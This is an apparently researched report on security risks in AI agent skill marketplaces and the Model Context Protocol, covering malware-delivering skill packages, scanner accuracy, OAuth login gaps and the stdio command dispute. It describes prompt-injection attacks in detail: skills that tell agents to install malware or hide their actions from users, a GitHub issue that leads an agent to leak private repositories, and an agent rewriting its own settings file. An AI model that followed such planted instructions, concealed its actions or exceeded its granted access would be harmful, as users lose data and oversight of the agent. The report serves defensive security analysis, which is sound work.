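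An abandoned server won't be fixed, so waiting doesn't help. Help Net Security suggests searching the firm's configurations for the deprecated packages and switching to the service owner's server where there is one. The firm could also check for deprecation before approving a server and allow only one server per service, so that the choice doesn't depend on which name a model produces.

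## Skill packages and the marketplaces that distribute them

The servers discussed so far give the invoice assistant tools. Its skill package contains instructions for doing the job, such as how to match an invoice to an order and what to do when a supplier's details have changed. Whoever writes those instructions can therefore influence how the assistant uses every tool it has, including the firm's own payment tool.

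### What the folder contains

Every skill package has a file called SKILL.md. It opens with a short block of metadata, including the skill's name and a description of its purpose, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Most packages contain only text. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,132 packages and found that 88.5% had no scripts.

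An agent loads a skill in stages, which Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe as follows:

1. At the start of a session, the agent reads the metadata.
2. When a request matches the skill's description, the agent reads the instructions.
3. When the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it.

This keeps the context short, so a user can install many skills at once. It also gives a hostile author three ways to attack. A misleading description can get the skill chosen for the wrong task, the instructions can misdirect the agent, and a script can do anything the session allows.

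An MCP server can also mislead a model through its tool descriptions, but a host can train or instruct the model not to follow commands in them. That defence doesn't work for skills, because a skill is useful only if the agent follows its instructions.

An ordinary software package usually runs its code when someone installs it or a program loads it. A skill acts while the agent works on a task, and Guo and colleagues point out that this lets the skill's author disguise an attack as part of the task. For example, reading a password file can look like setting up a login.

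Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill lets it direct an agent that already has the user's privileges, but gives the skill no new privileges of its own. They examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in the summer of 2026. They found evidence that half could run commands on the user's machine, and seven in ten had at least one capability of comparable reach, such as reading files or using credentials. Many useful skills need these capabilities, so the figures don't measure intent.

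Users have little chance of seeing this before they install a skill. The metadata can include an "allowed-tools" list. In at least one major agent, this list removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it names and leaves all other tools available, despite its name. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill's files could do.

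### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills

Published figures for the share of skills that are bad range from 0.16% to 46.8%, largely because they measure different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, though its author may be honest. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that a scanner associates with attacks. A malicious skill was written to harm the user.

Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 26.1% of the skills they studied, mainly as vulnerable or suspicious. They collected the skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced the format. They used fixed rules and a set of text classifiers to pick out candidates, then used a language model to assess each one. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying the versions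 of the libraries they use. Another 8.1% of the total had medium-severity problems.

The remaining 5.2% matched a high-severity pattern, which the researchers say strongly suggests malicious intent. But they had set each pattern's severity in advance, regardless of the skill's purpose. When they reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. The other 64 might have been careless work, such as a backup script that sends files to the wrong place.

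Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for malicious behaviour directly. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and flagged 4,287 that matched risky patterns. They ran each flagged skill in a sealed environment baited with fake passwords and keys. Of the flagged skills, 762 did something notable, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A single actor was behind 54% of the malicious skills, so the rate depends heavily on whether one prolific attacker is active.

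That figure is a lower bound. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the tests could miss a skill that waits for a particular date or request. The team re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed. If the same share of all the unconfirmed candidates were attacks, the total would rise to about 235 skills, or 0.24%. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired. The rate would be about 4% if that share of the unconfirmed candidates were malicious too, but the study doesn't establish what those skills would have done.

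ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, a personal agent that often has access to its user's accounts and files. In early February 2026, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, essentially all that ClawHub had ever hosted. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) reports that 13.4% had at least one critical issue and that Snyk's staff confirmed 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious. The malicious count is a lower bound because the staff didn't have time to review every skill the scanners had flagged.

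The highest rates of flagged skills come from the marketplaces' own scanners. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that these scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

| Study | Marketplaces and date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Any risky pattern | 26.1% |
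| Liu, Wang and colleagues | The same | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour that two reviewers confirmed | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, February 2026 | A critical issue | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same | Malicious skills that staff confirmed | 1.9% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Three marketplaces, March 2026 | Flags from the marketplaces' scanners | 6–46.8% |
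| Pandey and colleagues | skillsmp.com and ClawHub, July and August 2026 | A model's verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious" | About 5% |

Researchers sometimes mix these categories up. Holzbauer and colleagues cite the 26.1% as a "share of malicious skills" similar to the marketplaces' figures, although Liu, Wang and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The two confirmed rates are a firm's best evidence of how often a skill's author intends harm. They suggest that between one skill in 600 and one in 50 is malicious, depending on the marketplace, not counting an unknown number of better-hidden attacks.

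### How context changes a scanner's verdict

Scanners often disagree about which skills are malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 72% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 33 skills were flagged by all five.

Some false alarms occur because scanners usually read a skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that logs in to servers and restarts programs looks alarming on its own, but it makes sense in a project for managing servers. To test the effect of this context, the researchers took skills that two scanners had rated as high risk and gave a language model information about the GitHub project around each one. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

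This result applies only to skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it is not a rate for all skills. It also leaves out ClawHub, where the best-documented attacks took place, because ClawHub hosts its skills itself and there is no GitHub project to check.

The method may also clear some malicious skills. The 15 remaining cases were those where the project itself looked suspicious, so an attacker who copied a respectable project and added one harmful skill might go undetected. The model saw only short extracts of each project, including at most three files of 100 lines each. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all benign. That's encouraging, but a sample of 18 is small enough that up to 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious.

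The study makes a good case that most flags are false alarms, but a much weaker one that only 0.52% of them are justified.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early 2026, attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub in bulk, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco statement that the attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Guo and colleagues cite a higher count of 1,184 from the security company Antiy.

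The 20% figure doesn't fit the size of the registry in March. ClawHub listed 18,412 skills on 9 March, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, and 800 is only 4.3% of that. 800 is 20% of the 3,984 skills in Snyk's scan from early February, but Snyk found critical issues in only 534 of those. For the percentage to be right, Snyk would have to have missed at least 266 malicious skills. More likely, someone divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

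The counts may also include many copies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one party that generated more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. They count a skill again if someone republishes it under a new name, and other investigators may do the same. So "over 800" is a plausible number of uploads, but it is a poor guide to how many different attacks there were. None of these figures measures how many users lost anything.

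Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, many of which the marketplace had already removed. They recovered these from the stored history of the files. Of the 703, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, which works like this:

1. The skill offers something plausible, such as help with Google Workspace.
2. Its instructions claim that the skill needs a helper program first, and link to a download.
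3. The agent installs the program, or the user does so at the agent's request.
4. The program is malware, which may steal passwords or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

The skill's own folder may contain no harmful code. In one example, the download was a password-protected archive, and the skill's instructions supplied the password. The agent could open the archive, but an automatic scanner that didn't read the instructions could not.

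The researchers built this collection by starting from public reports and then looking for other skills by the same accounts, so it overrepresents well-publicised campaigns. Two accounts published 81% of the skills. The paper's summary describes the set as dominated by a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign, but its analysis attributes only 247 skills, or 35%, to that campaign.

The sources also disagree about how common prompt injection is in malicious skills. Snyk found it in 91% of its confirmed cases, while Guo and colleagues say it is nearly absent from theirs. Much of the gap may come from how they classify fake prerequisites. The text of a fake prerequisite misleads the agent, which is a form of prompt injection, but the program it leads to is ordinary malware. Guo and colleagues use a fake prerequisite as their example of prompt injection early in the paper, but later count most such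 skills as malware delivery. Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded where each flaw appeared, and found 84% in the text of SKILL.md and 8.5% in code. A firm that checks only the scripts would therefore miss most of these flaws.

A few skills attack the agent itself. Guo and colleagues found 12 in their collection. One was designed to change the agent's purpose so that it would collect other agents' instructions and spread a message to them. Another instructed the agent not to explain what it was doing, which would keep the user from noticing anything odd.

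### How well scanners work

MalSkillBench tests scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Real attacks are too alike to make a broad test, so a language model modified not to refuse wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills. The researchers ran each of these with a real coding agent in a sealed environment and kept those that showed the intended behaviour. They also kept prompt injections that the agent recognised and refused to follow, so the test measures whether scanners can spot an attack, even one that might fail against a careful model.

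Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The table shows five of the twelve configurations tested. The last column applies each scanner's results to a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are malicious, the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision | Benign skills flagged, out of 4,000 | Recall on the 703 real attacks | Precision if 0.16% are malicious |
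|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (with a language model) | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 | At least 92% | 0.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with a language model) | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 | 98.2% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 | 74.0% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 | 77.2% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 | 87.9% | 26% |

Precision falls sharply because malicious skills make up about half of the benchmark but only a tiny part of a marketplace. Among 100,000 skills, 160 would be malicious. Sentry's scanner would catch about 157 of them but also flag around 23,400 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 150 would be correct. If 1.9% of skills were malicious, the rate Snyk confirmed on ClawHub, about one flag in 13 would be correct. A marketplace that removed everything the scanner flagged would lose nearly a quarter of its harmless skills.

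The false-alarm comparison favours VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, because the benign skills in the benchmark had all passed ClawHub's own screening, which uses VirusTotal. VirusTotal seems to do much better in that comparison, but Holzbauer and colleagues found that it flagged 36% of ClawHub's skills overall.

VirusTotal's recall depends even more on which skills are in the test. It caught 99% of the real attacks that delivered malware but only 9% of those that stole credentials by other means. Across all the real attacks, it ranks third at best, behind Cisco and Sentry. Guo and colleagues rank it second, but by their breakdown Sentry caught at least 648 of the 703. A firm that chose VirusTotal for its record against last spring's attacks would have little protection if attackers stopped using fake prerequisites.

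Sentry caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, which contradicts another claim in the paper's summary, that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Other scanners did have this weakness. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 99% on malicious code to 75% on prompt injection, and the rule-based version of Cisco's scanner caught only 19% of the injections.

Tools built for other purposes did worse. GuardDog, which looks for malicious software packages, caught 15% of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector, flagged every skill in the benchmark, including the benign ones. Combining the two kinds of tool didn't help much, because neither can detect whether a skill's behavior fits its purpose. For example, a request for a password is normal in a skill that logs in to a mail server but suspicious in one that formats text.

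SKILLLITE, the detector that Ou and colleagues propose, tries to make that comparison. It first collects evidence of risky behaviour from the whole folder. A small language model then infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need and compares the evidence with that. SKILLLITE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 on MalSkillBench. This is a modest improvement on the 0.886 that Sentry scored in the benchmark's own tests, and one of SKILLLITE's developers, Wenbo Guo, also led the work on MalSkillBench. On a benchmark of real malicious skills, SKILLLITE scored 0.807.

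Scanners are most useful for choosing which skills a person should read first, and much less useful as proof that a skill is safe, especially since attackers can test their skills against public scanners before uploading them.

### What marketplaces check

ClawHub reviews and scans the skills that developers upload, and it distributes the files itself. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and applies more than 50 detection rules, but mostly links to files on GitHub. Skills.sh also links to GitHub and doesn't require publishers to log in. The marketplace adds a skill to its catalogue when somebody installs the skill with its command-line tool, if the tool is set to report usage. Outside companies scan the skills, and users can see the results.

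Screening does not always lead to removal. When Snyk published its report in February 2026, eight of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub. By contrast, the registries removed all 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported to them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation of their findings, although a registry might simply remove whatever a university team reports.

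When a marketplace links to a skill on GitHub, someone who takes over an abandoned account name can also replace the skill after the marketplace has scanned it. The same can happen to models on Hugging Face. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven vulnerable projects containing 121 skills. Most had few users, but one skill had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies of the files.

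Even a marketplace that keeps its own copies can't check instructions that a skill fetches later. Moltbook, a social network for agents, offered a skill whose instructions had the agent check the site every few hours for a new version and replace the old one. Snyk found no attack through this skill, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the site's operator could have used it to take control of 1.5 million users' agents. Pinning such a skill's version would achieve little unless the firm also removed the update instruction.

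A skill's popularity is only weak evidence that it is safe. On Skills.sh, 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installations were flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19% of all skills. Snyk also warns that publishers can inflate their download counts.

Marketplaces could afford to check skills more thoroughly. Checking a skill against its surrounding project cost Holzbauer and colleagues about one US cent. At that price, checking all 238,180 skills in their collection would cost around $2,300, though people would still have to review whatever the check flagged.

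Checking skills is easier for a firm than for a marketplace, because the firm needs to check only the few it uses. The packages that Liu, Wang and colleagues studied averaged 287 lines, short enough for someone who knows the firm's payment procedures to read in full. That person could reject any skill that requires a separate download, delete scripts the firm doesn't need and remove tools from the pre-approved list. The firm should then install its own copy of the version that person reviewed.

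### Instructions that arrive without a marketplace

Many skills never pass through a marketplace. Of the 238,180 skills Holzbauer and colleagues collected, 91,583 (38%) came only from their search of GitHub. Snyk also found four malicious skills that were in a GitHub project but not on ClawHub.

A software project may also include an instruction file that isn't a skill, such as AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to work on the project, including how to run its tests. A developer who downloads the project gets this file with the code, and a coding agent may follow it without the developer choosing to install anything.

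An AGENTS.md file applies to the whole project, so it isn't strictly a skill package, which an agent selects for a particular task. But it carries the same central risk, because its author can direct an agent that holds the user's authority. Since the file never goes through marketplace screening, protection has to come from the people who approve changes to the project and from the host, which could require the developer's approval before following instructions from a newly downloaded folder.

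A malicious skill can also leave instructions outside its own folder. One skill that Guo and colleagues found, project-init, added a command to Claude Code's settings. The command fetched and ran code from the attacker at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not end the attack, so a firm that finds one should also check the agent's settings and any other instruction files the skill could have changed.

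## What MCP leaves undefined, and who should fix it

A firm can delete a malicious skill or replace a hostile server, but if the fault lies in MCP itself, the new server will have it too because it follows the same rules. Some critics call MCP insecure by design. Anthropic, which created MCP, has replied to at least one of them that the problem lies in how developers use it. Deciding who is right requires a clear test for when a protocol is at fault.

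### A test for a protocol-level flaw

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, propose such a test. An attack reveals a protocol-level flaw if it meets three conditions:

1. The protocol allows every step of the attack, so all parties can follow the specification throughout.
2. The attack defeats a security goal that the specification itself states.
3. The specification lacks a particular mechanism that would stop the attack, and none of its existing rules stops it.

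The second condition rules out criticizing a protocol for failing at something it was never designed to do, and the third requires critics to name what is missing.

The researchers count a party as compliant only if it obeys every MUST and every SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard. By this standard, a remote MCP server that anyone can use without logging in is not a protocol-level flaw, because although MCP permits such a server, it also has a login procedure that the operator could have switched on. The test helps decide who has to act, but it doesn't measure how common or harmful a problem is.

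Lotfi and colleagues wrote the test for A2A, but its conditions could apply to any protocol. They report 11 such flaws in A2A and checked each attack against a formal model of the protocol. Applying the test to MCP without such a model is less rigorous, and some of the answers are debatable.

### An ordinary bug in mcp-remote

CVE-2025-6514, a publicly catalogued vulnerability, fails the first condition. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote, an npm package that connects clients to remote servers. During login, the client gets the login page's address from information the server controls. According to MCPowered's *MCP security best practices*, mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system's shell, the program that runs typed commands, so a malicious server could embed a command in the address and have it run on the user's computer.

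A client has to open a login page, but MCP doesn't require it to use a shell to do so. MCP's security guidance now forbids using a shell for this and tells clients to accept only ordinary web addresses. A client that follows the guidance isn't vulnerable, and the developers of mcp-remote could fix their package without a change to the protocol.

MCP did create the opportunity for the bug, since every client with a login procedure has to handle an address from a server it may not trust. Other developers can easily make the same mistake, which is a good reason to publish guidance, but each can also fix it on their own.

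### How MCP's login rules developed

MCP seems to have had no standard login procedure when it launched in November 2024, because its March 2025 changelog lists an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 as a new feature. Later revisions closed gaps in that framework.

| Revision | Main change | Attack it blocks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A standard login procedure | Strangers use a private server | Servers don't have to use it |
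| June 2025 | Tokens name the server they are for | A look-alike server reuses a token at the real one | Servers that don't check the name |
| November 2025 | Clients identify themselves with a web address | An impostor registers under a known client's name | Impostors on the user's own computer |
| July 2026 | Clients check who issued a login code | A client sends a code to the wrong authorization server | Authorization servers that don't name themselves |

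The June 2025 change addresses a kind of phishing. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* describes a customer who searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that only seems legitimate. In the invoice example, an employee might connect the assistant to a fake copy of the firm's mail server. The copy points the client to the real authorization server, so the employee sees the real login page and approves. The client receives a valid token and sends it to the copy, whose owner can then use it at the real mail server.

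To prevent this, the client must now state which server it wants the token for. A token requested for the copy carries the copy's address, and the real mail server must reject it. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the change is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

The protection works only if the client names the server the token is for, the authorization server writes that name into the token, and the mail server checks it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to send the name whether or not the authorization server supports it, which suggests that some don't. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit both the client's naming step and the mail server's check.

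### Who the client is

Under the March 2025 rules, a client could register with an authorization server automatically and receive an ID. This is convenient when the two have no prior connection, but the client supplies its own name. In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol changelog recommended client metadata documents instead. With this method, the client's ID is the web address of a document that lists the client's name and the addresses to which an authorization server may send login codes. An impostor can't publish a document on the real client's domain. Parecki (2025), who helped with the authorization rules, says this was one of the two changes that excited him most.

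The method works less well for programs on the user's own computer, which usually receive authorization codes at a local address. A malicious program on the same machine can give the real client's web address as its ID and wait for the code at its own local address. The authorization server then fetches the real client's document, and the user sees the real client's name.

A better client ID also doesn't solve an older problem with servers that act as go-betweens. Suppose the firm's mail server passes requests on to a large email provider:

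1. The provider knows the mail server as a single client, whoever is using it. After an employee approves that client once, the provider leaves a cookie in the employee's browser and doesn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the mail server, gives his own address for login codes, and sends the employee a link.
3. The employee clicks. The provider finds the cookie and skips its approval page.
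4. The mail server sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can now use the employee's mail.

The mail server is a confused deputy here. The security guidance requires such a server to get the user's approval for each client separately before contacting the provider. An attacker could presumably publish their own metadata document, so the approval page matters more than the form of the client ID.

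### Who issued the code

The July 2026 revision addressed the mix-up attack, in which a client sends a valid login code to a hostile authorization server. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the attack is more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

Earlier protections don't prevent mix-up attacks. PKCE, an OAuth safeguard, has the client prove that it started the login by presenting a secret along with the authorization code. In a mix-up, the client sends both to the attacker. Naming the intended server doesn't help either, because the attacker's authorization server can intercept the request before it reaches the honest one.

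The client must now check the authorization server's name in the reply. If the name is missing, the client must reject the reply if the server has announced that it always includes its name. Otherwise, the client proceeds as before. An honest server that never includes its name therefore leaves its users exposed, even if their clients follow every rule. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

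By the strict test, the July revision closed this flaw, because a fully compliant authorization server follows the SHOULD and names itself.

The same revision also includes a rule that clients must store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another. Without that rule, a server could switch its clients to a new authorization server and cause them to present credentials for the old one.

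The additions have created new risks. A client finds the right authorization server by fetching addresses that the MCP server supplies, so a malicious MCP server can make the client fetch addresses inside the firm's private network. An authorization server that accepts client metadata documents has the same problem, because it fetches an address supplied by a client it doesn't know. The security guidance recommends blocking private addresses in both cases.

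### What stays optional

Authorization is still OPTIONAL in MCP. Remote servers that support it SHOULD follow the standard procedure. Local servers that communicate over stdio, the channel through which programs on one machine exchange text, SHOULD NOT follow it and instead take their credentials from their computer's settings. Therefore, none of the changes in the table protects a local server.

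Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues, who found 7,973 live remote MCP servers in May 2026. Of these, 40.55%, or about 3,230, offered tools to anyone without a login. Waxell points out that such servers comply with the specification. Some of them may have no reason to require a login. The percentage doesn't distinguish a server that gives weather forecasts, which can reasonably serve everybody, from one that reads a firm's mail, which can't.

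### A valid token with too much access

Even a perfect login procedure would not determine how much a token allows. A case from May 2025 involved the MCP server for GitHub, where developers keep code in public and private repositories. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, users gave the server's tools blanket access to act for them, which could include permission to read and write in every repository. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private material into a public repository without the user's knowledge.

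Tools that aren't malicious can lead to the same damage. Anyone can post an issue in most public repositories, so a stranger could post one containing an instruction to describe the user's private projects in a public reply. When the user asks the agent to review new issues, it may follow the instruction, open the private repositories and publish what it finds, which would make it a confused deputy.

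This attack passes every login check. The token is genuine and names the right server, the right authorization server issued it, and the user approved it.

A narrower token would limit the damage. OAuth tokens carry scopes, which label what the holder may do, such as reading files. Under the MCP rules, clients should request only the scopes they need, and since November 2025 a server can request more when a task requires them. But if a server doesn't specify the scopes for a request, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to be minimal, and they list publishing every possible scope as a common mistake in their guidance. If a developer makes this mistake, a compliant client can request far more access than it needs.

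Narrow scopes work best when the user's tasks are separate. An agent that can read only one public repository has nothing private to leak. But if a developer works on public and private code in the same session, the agent needs access to both, which again gives it everything the attack requires.

Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* traces the confused deputy to missing information, because a server has no inherent way to identify which user made a request. This is true of servers without a login and of those that use one powerful account for everyone. It doesn't explain the GitHub attack, because that server can identify the user from the token it receives. But the server can't determine whether the call came from the user's request or from the stranger's text. The host can't reliably determine this either, because the model receives both as one sequence. A field for the origin of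 each request would be easy to add to MCP, but nobody could fill it in with confidence.

### What the NSA found missing

The NSA's guidance, published in May 2026, covers four other gaps, in identity, token lifetime, approval and logs. The July revision has since changed part of what the guidance describes.

MCP did not define how to tie a session to a person's identity. Many implementations had no login, according to the NSA, and many others had no roles that would, for example, let one employee read records and another delete them. In July the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. A client that uses authorization must now send its token with every request. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a half-finished batch of payments, gives the client a reference number for it and must not accept that number as proof of identity. This addresses the complaint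 about sessions but leaves each server's developer to implement the checks. MCP still has no common set of roles, though scopes can serve some of the same purpose.

The NSA also objected that MCP relies on bearer tokens but has no rules for renewing, cancelling or replacing them. A stolen token works until it expires, so one that lasts a year is much more dangerous than one that lasts an hour. Servers must reject expired tokens, but MCP sets no maximum lifetime. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because MCP requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which has rules for renewing tokens.

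On user approval, the NSA quotes MCP's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The agency adds that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities without a new approval request, as in the rug pulls described earlier. The July revision gives clients better ways to learn that a list of tools has changed, but its changelog includes no requirement to ask the user for approval again.

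If the invoice assistant pays the wrong account, the firm needs logs to find out which text led to the payment. The NSA found that MCP leaves the design of audit logs to developers, many of whom record little or nothing. The July revision describes a standard but optional way to label requests, so that a firm can follow one call from the host through the server to whatever the server contacts.

The agency was also concerned that MCP lets servers make requests of their clients, which reverses the usual direction. The maintainers now allow this only while the server is handling a request from the client. They also say new software should no longer support sampling, the feature that lets a server use the host's model to generate text. Sampling will keep working for at least a year after the July revision.

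The guidance gives no counts for its claims about what "many" implementations do. It also lists flaws in products alongside gaps in the protocol. One example is a bug in the testing tool MCP-Inspector that let attackers run commands, which the developers fixed in version 0.14.1. Readers who treat the whole list as evidence against MCP will overestimate how much is wrong with the protocol.

### The dispute over local commands

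The sharpest disagreement is over how a host starts a local server. The official MCP software kit runs a command from the host's settings, such as the one that starts the mail server, and then exchanges messages with the resulting program over stdio.

On 15 April 2026, OX Security reported that the official MCP development kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust run any command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP.

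This is harmless when the owner of a computer writes the settings, because the owner can run commands anyway. It becomes dangerous when a product lets someone else supply the command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, which had a feature for adding custom local servers. The company went on to run its own commands on six live services with paying customers. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several cases:

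| Product | Who could supply the command | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letta AI | Any customer with an account | The settings page offered only remote servers, but the service also accepted local ones |
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach the service | The service gave working access to visitors who hadn't logged in |
| Flowise | A user who could add servers | A filter allowed only certain commands, but one of them could run others |
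| Windsurf | The author of a web page | The agent followed a hidden instruction and changed its own settings file |

OX exaggerates when it calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click". In its own account, the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. Once the agent has the prompt, though, the user gets no chance to refuse the change.

### How many systems are exposed

OX reports more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Neither its announcement nor its technical article explains how it reached these totals. Download counts are a particularly poor measure of risk, because a program that always starts the same server isn't exposed, however often people download it.

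OX does give a source for one smaller count. It found 915 LangFlow installations through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. That is less than half a percent of 200,000. Anyone could reach these installations, but OX doesn't say that it tested each one.

The evidence for individual products is much stronger. OX lists ten products with entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, two of them under the same entry number. Three of the ten had fixes at the time of the announcement. The list shows that several teams independently made the same dangerous mistake, which supports OX's view that the software kit makes the mistake too easy.

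OX also reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test server. This is a weakness in the registries, but it has little to do with the disputed behaviour. A user who installs a malicious local server chooses to run its code, and that code would still run even if the kit checked every command.

### Anthropic's answer and the proposed fix

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the protocol. It described the way the kit starts servers as a secure default and left developers to check what they pass to it. The *Ox Security Report*, a post by flyingpenguin, collects similar answers from others. The developers of FastMCP, a popular kit for building servers, replied that the stdio method is meant to start programs. Cursor pointed out that its users have to accept a change to the settings file. The same post reports that, after OX's first report,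 Anthropic added a warning to its security notes advising caution with stdio connections.

OX responds that developers have a poor record of making such checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told the magazine that OX's research exposed "a shocking gap", but he did not report any tests of his own.

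OX proposed that the kit either accept only commands from a preset list or require developers to switch on a clearly labelled unsafe mode before it runs anything else. Either change could protect a product only after its developers installed the new version, although OX claims the protection would instantly reach every product built on the kit. The list could also fail as Flowise's filter did, because common launchers for MCP servers can run almost any program. The labelled mode seems more useful. It would warn developers at the moment of the mistake, with little inconvenience to anyone else, though it wouldn't stop a careless developer.

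MCP's guidance already requires a client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the full command, warn that it runs code on the computer, and wait for approval. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) dates this consent requirement to November 2025, five months before OX's announcement.

The rule suits a developer who installs a server on a personal laptop, but not Letta AI or LangFlow, where the attacker would be the one who sees the warning and the computer belongs to someone else. For services that start local servers on request, the guidance recommends running each server in a sandbox and requiring extra permission for dangerous commands. Both measures are only SHOULD-level, and it isn't clear that they cover web platforms like Letta AI and LangFlow.

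If they do, OX's case fails the first condition of the strict test, because a fully compliant platform would block the attack or at least contain it. The second condition is also doubtful, because MCP's stated goals mostly concern protecting a host's user, and the first victim here is the company that runs the platform. OX has found an unsafe default in a widely used software kit and serious bugs in the products built on it. Anthropic could improve the default without changing the protocol.

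### Is MCP insecure by design?

The broader charge against MCP rests on four claims:

1. MCP sets security goals for itself.
2. Parties can follow its rules and still defeat those goals.
3. A change to the rules would prevent this.
4. The change should come from the maintainers of MCP, and not from the developers who use it.

The first claim is easy to support. The March 2025 specification, in a copy hosted by Glama (2025), says users must understand and consent to every access to their data and every operation. Hosts must also get consent before they expose a user's data to a server. MCP's documentation admits that the protocol can't enforce these principles, but the admission alone doesn't answer the criticism, since any protocol could include one. The lack of enforcement is defensible for understanding, which no protocol can guarantee. It is less defensible for consent, because software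 can record exactly what a user approved.

The second claim is false for the mcp-remote bug and for servers that have no login. It seems true for a tool that changes after approval, since MCP permits the change without requiring new approval. A human in the loop SHOULD be able to refuse each call, but in the WhatsApp demonstration the user had that chance and confirmed the call anyway. The claim also seems true when text from one server misdirects another server's tools.

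Maloyan and Namiot measured higher attack rates with MCP than without it, which also bears on the second claim. Their experiment suggests that something about MCP systems raises the risk, at least for the 2024 models they tested. It doesn't show whether the cause is a rule or the way the hosts combined their tools, or which rule might be responsible. An experiment that changed one rule at a time would be more informative.

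MCP could require hosts to tie each approval to a hash of the tool's definition, since hosts are able to do this. No comparable remedy exists for injected text. Maloyan and Namiot tried blocking all data flow between servers, but that also blocks much useful work. A specification can't require a reliable way to separate instructions from data until someone knows how to build one.

Hosts are free to act now, without waiting for a new revision, and a firm choosing a host should prefer one that does. A defender can cite this against the fourth claim, but when a safeguard is optional, some developers will leave it out, as the 40% of remote servers without a login suggest.

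| Problem | Protocol-level flaw by the strict test? | Who should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell bug in mcp-remote | No | The package's developers |
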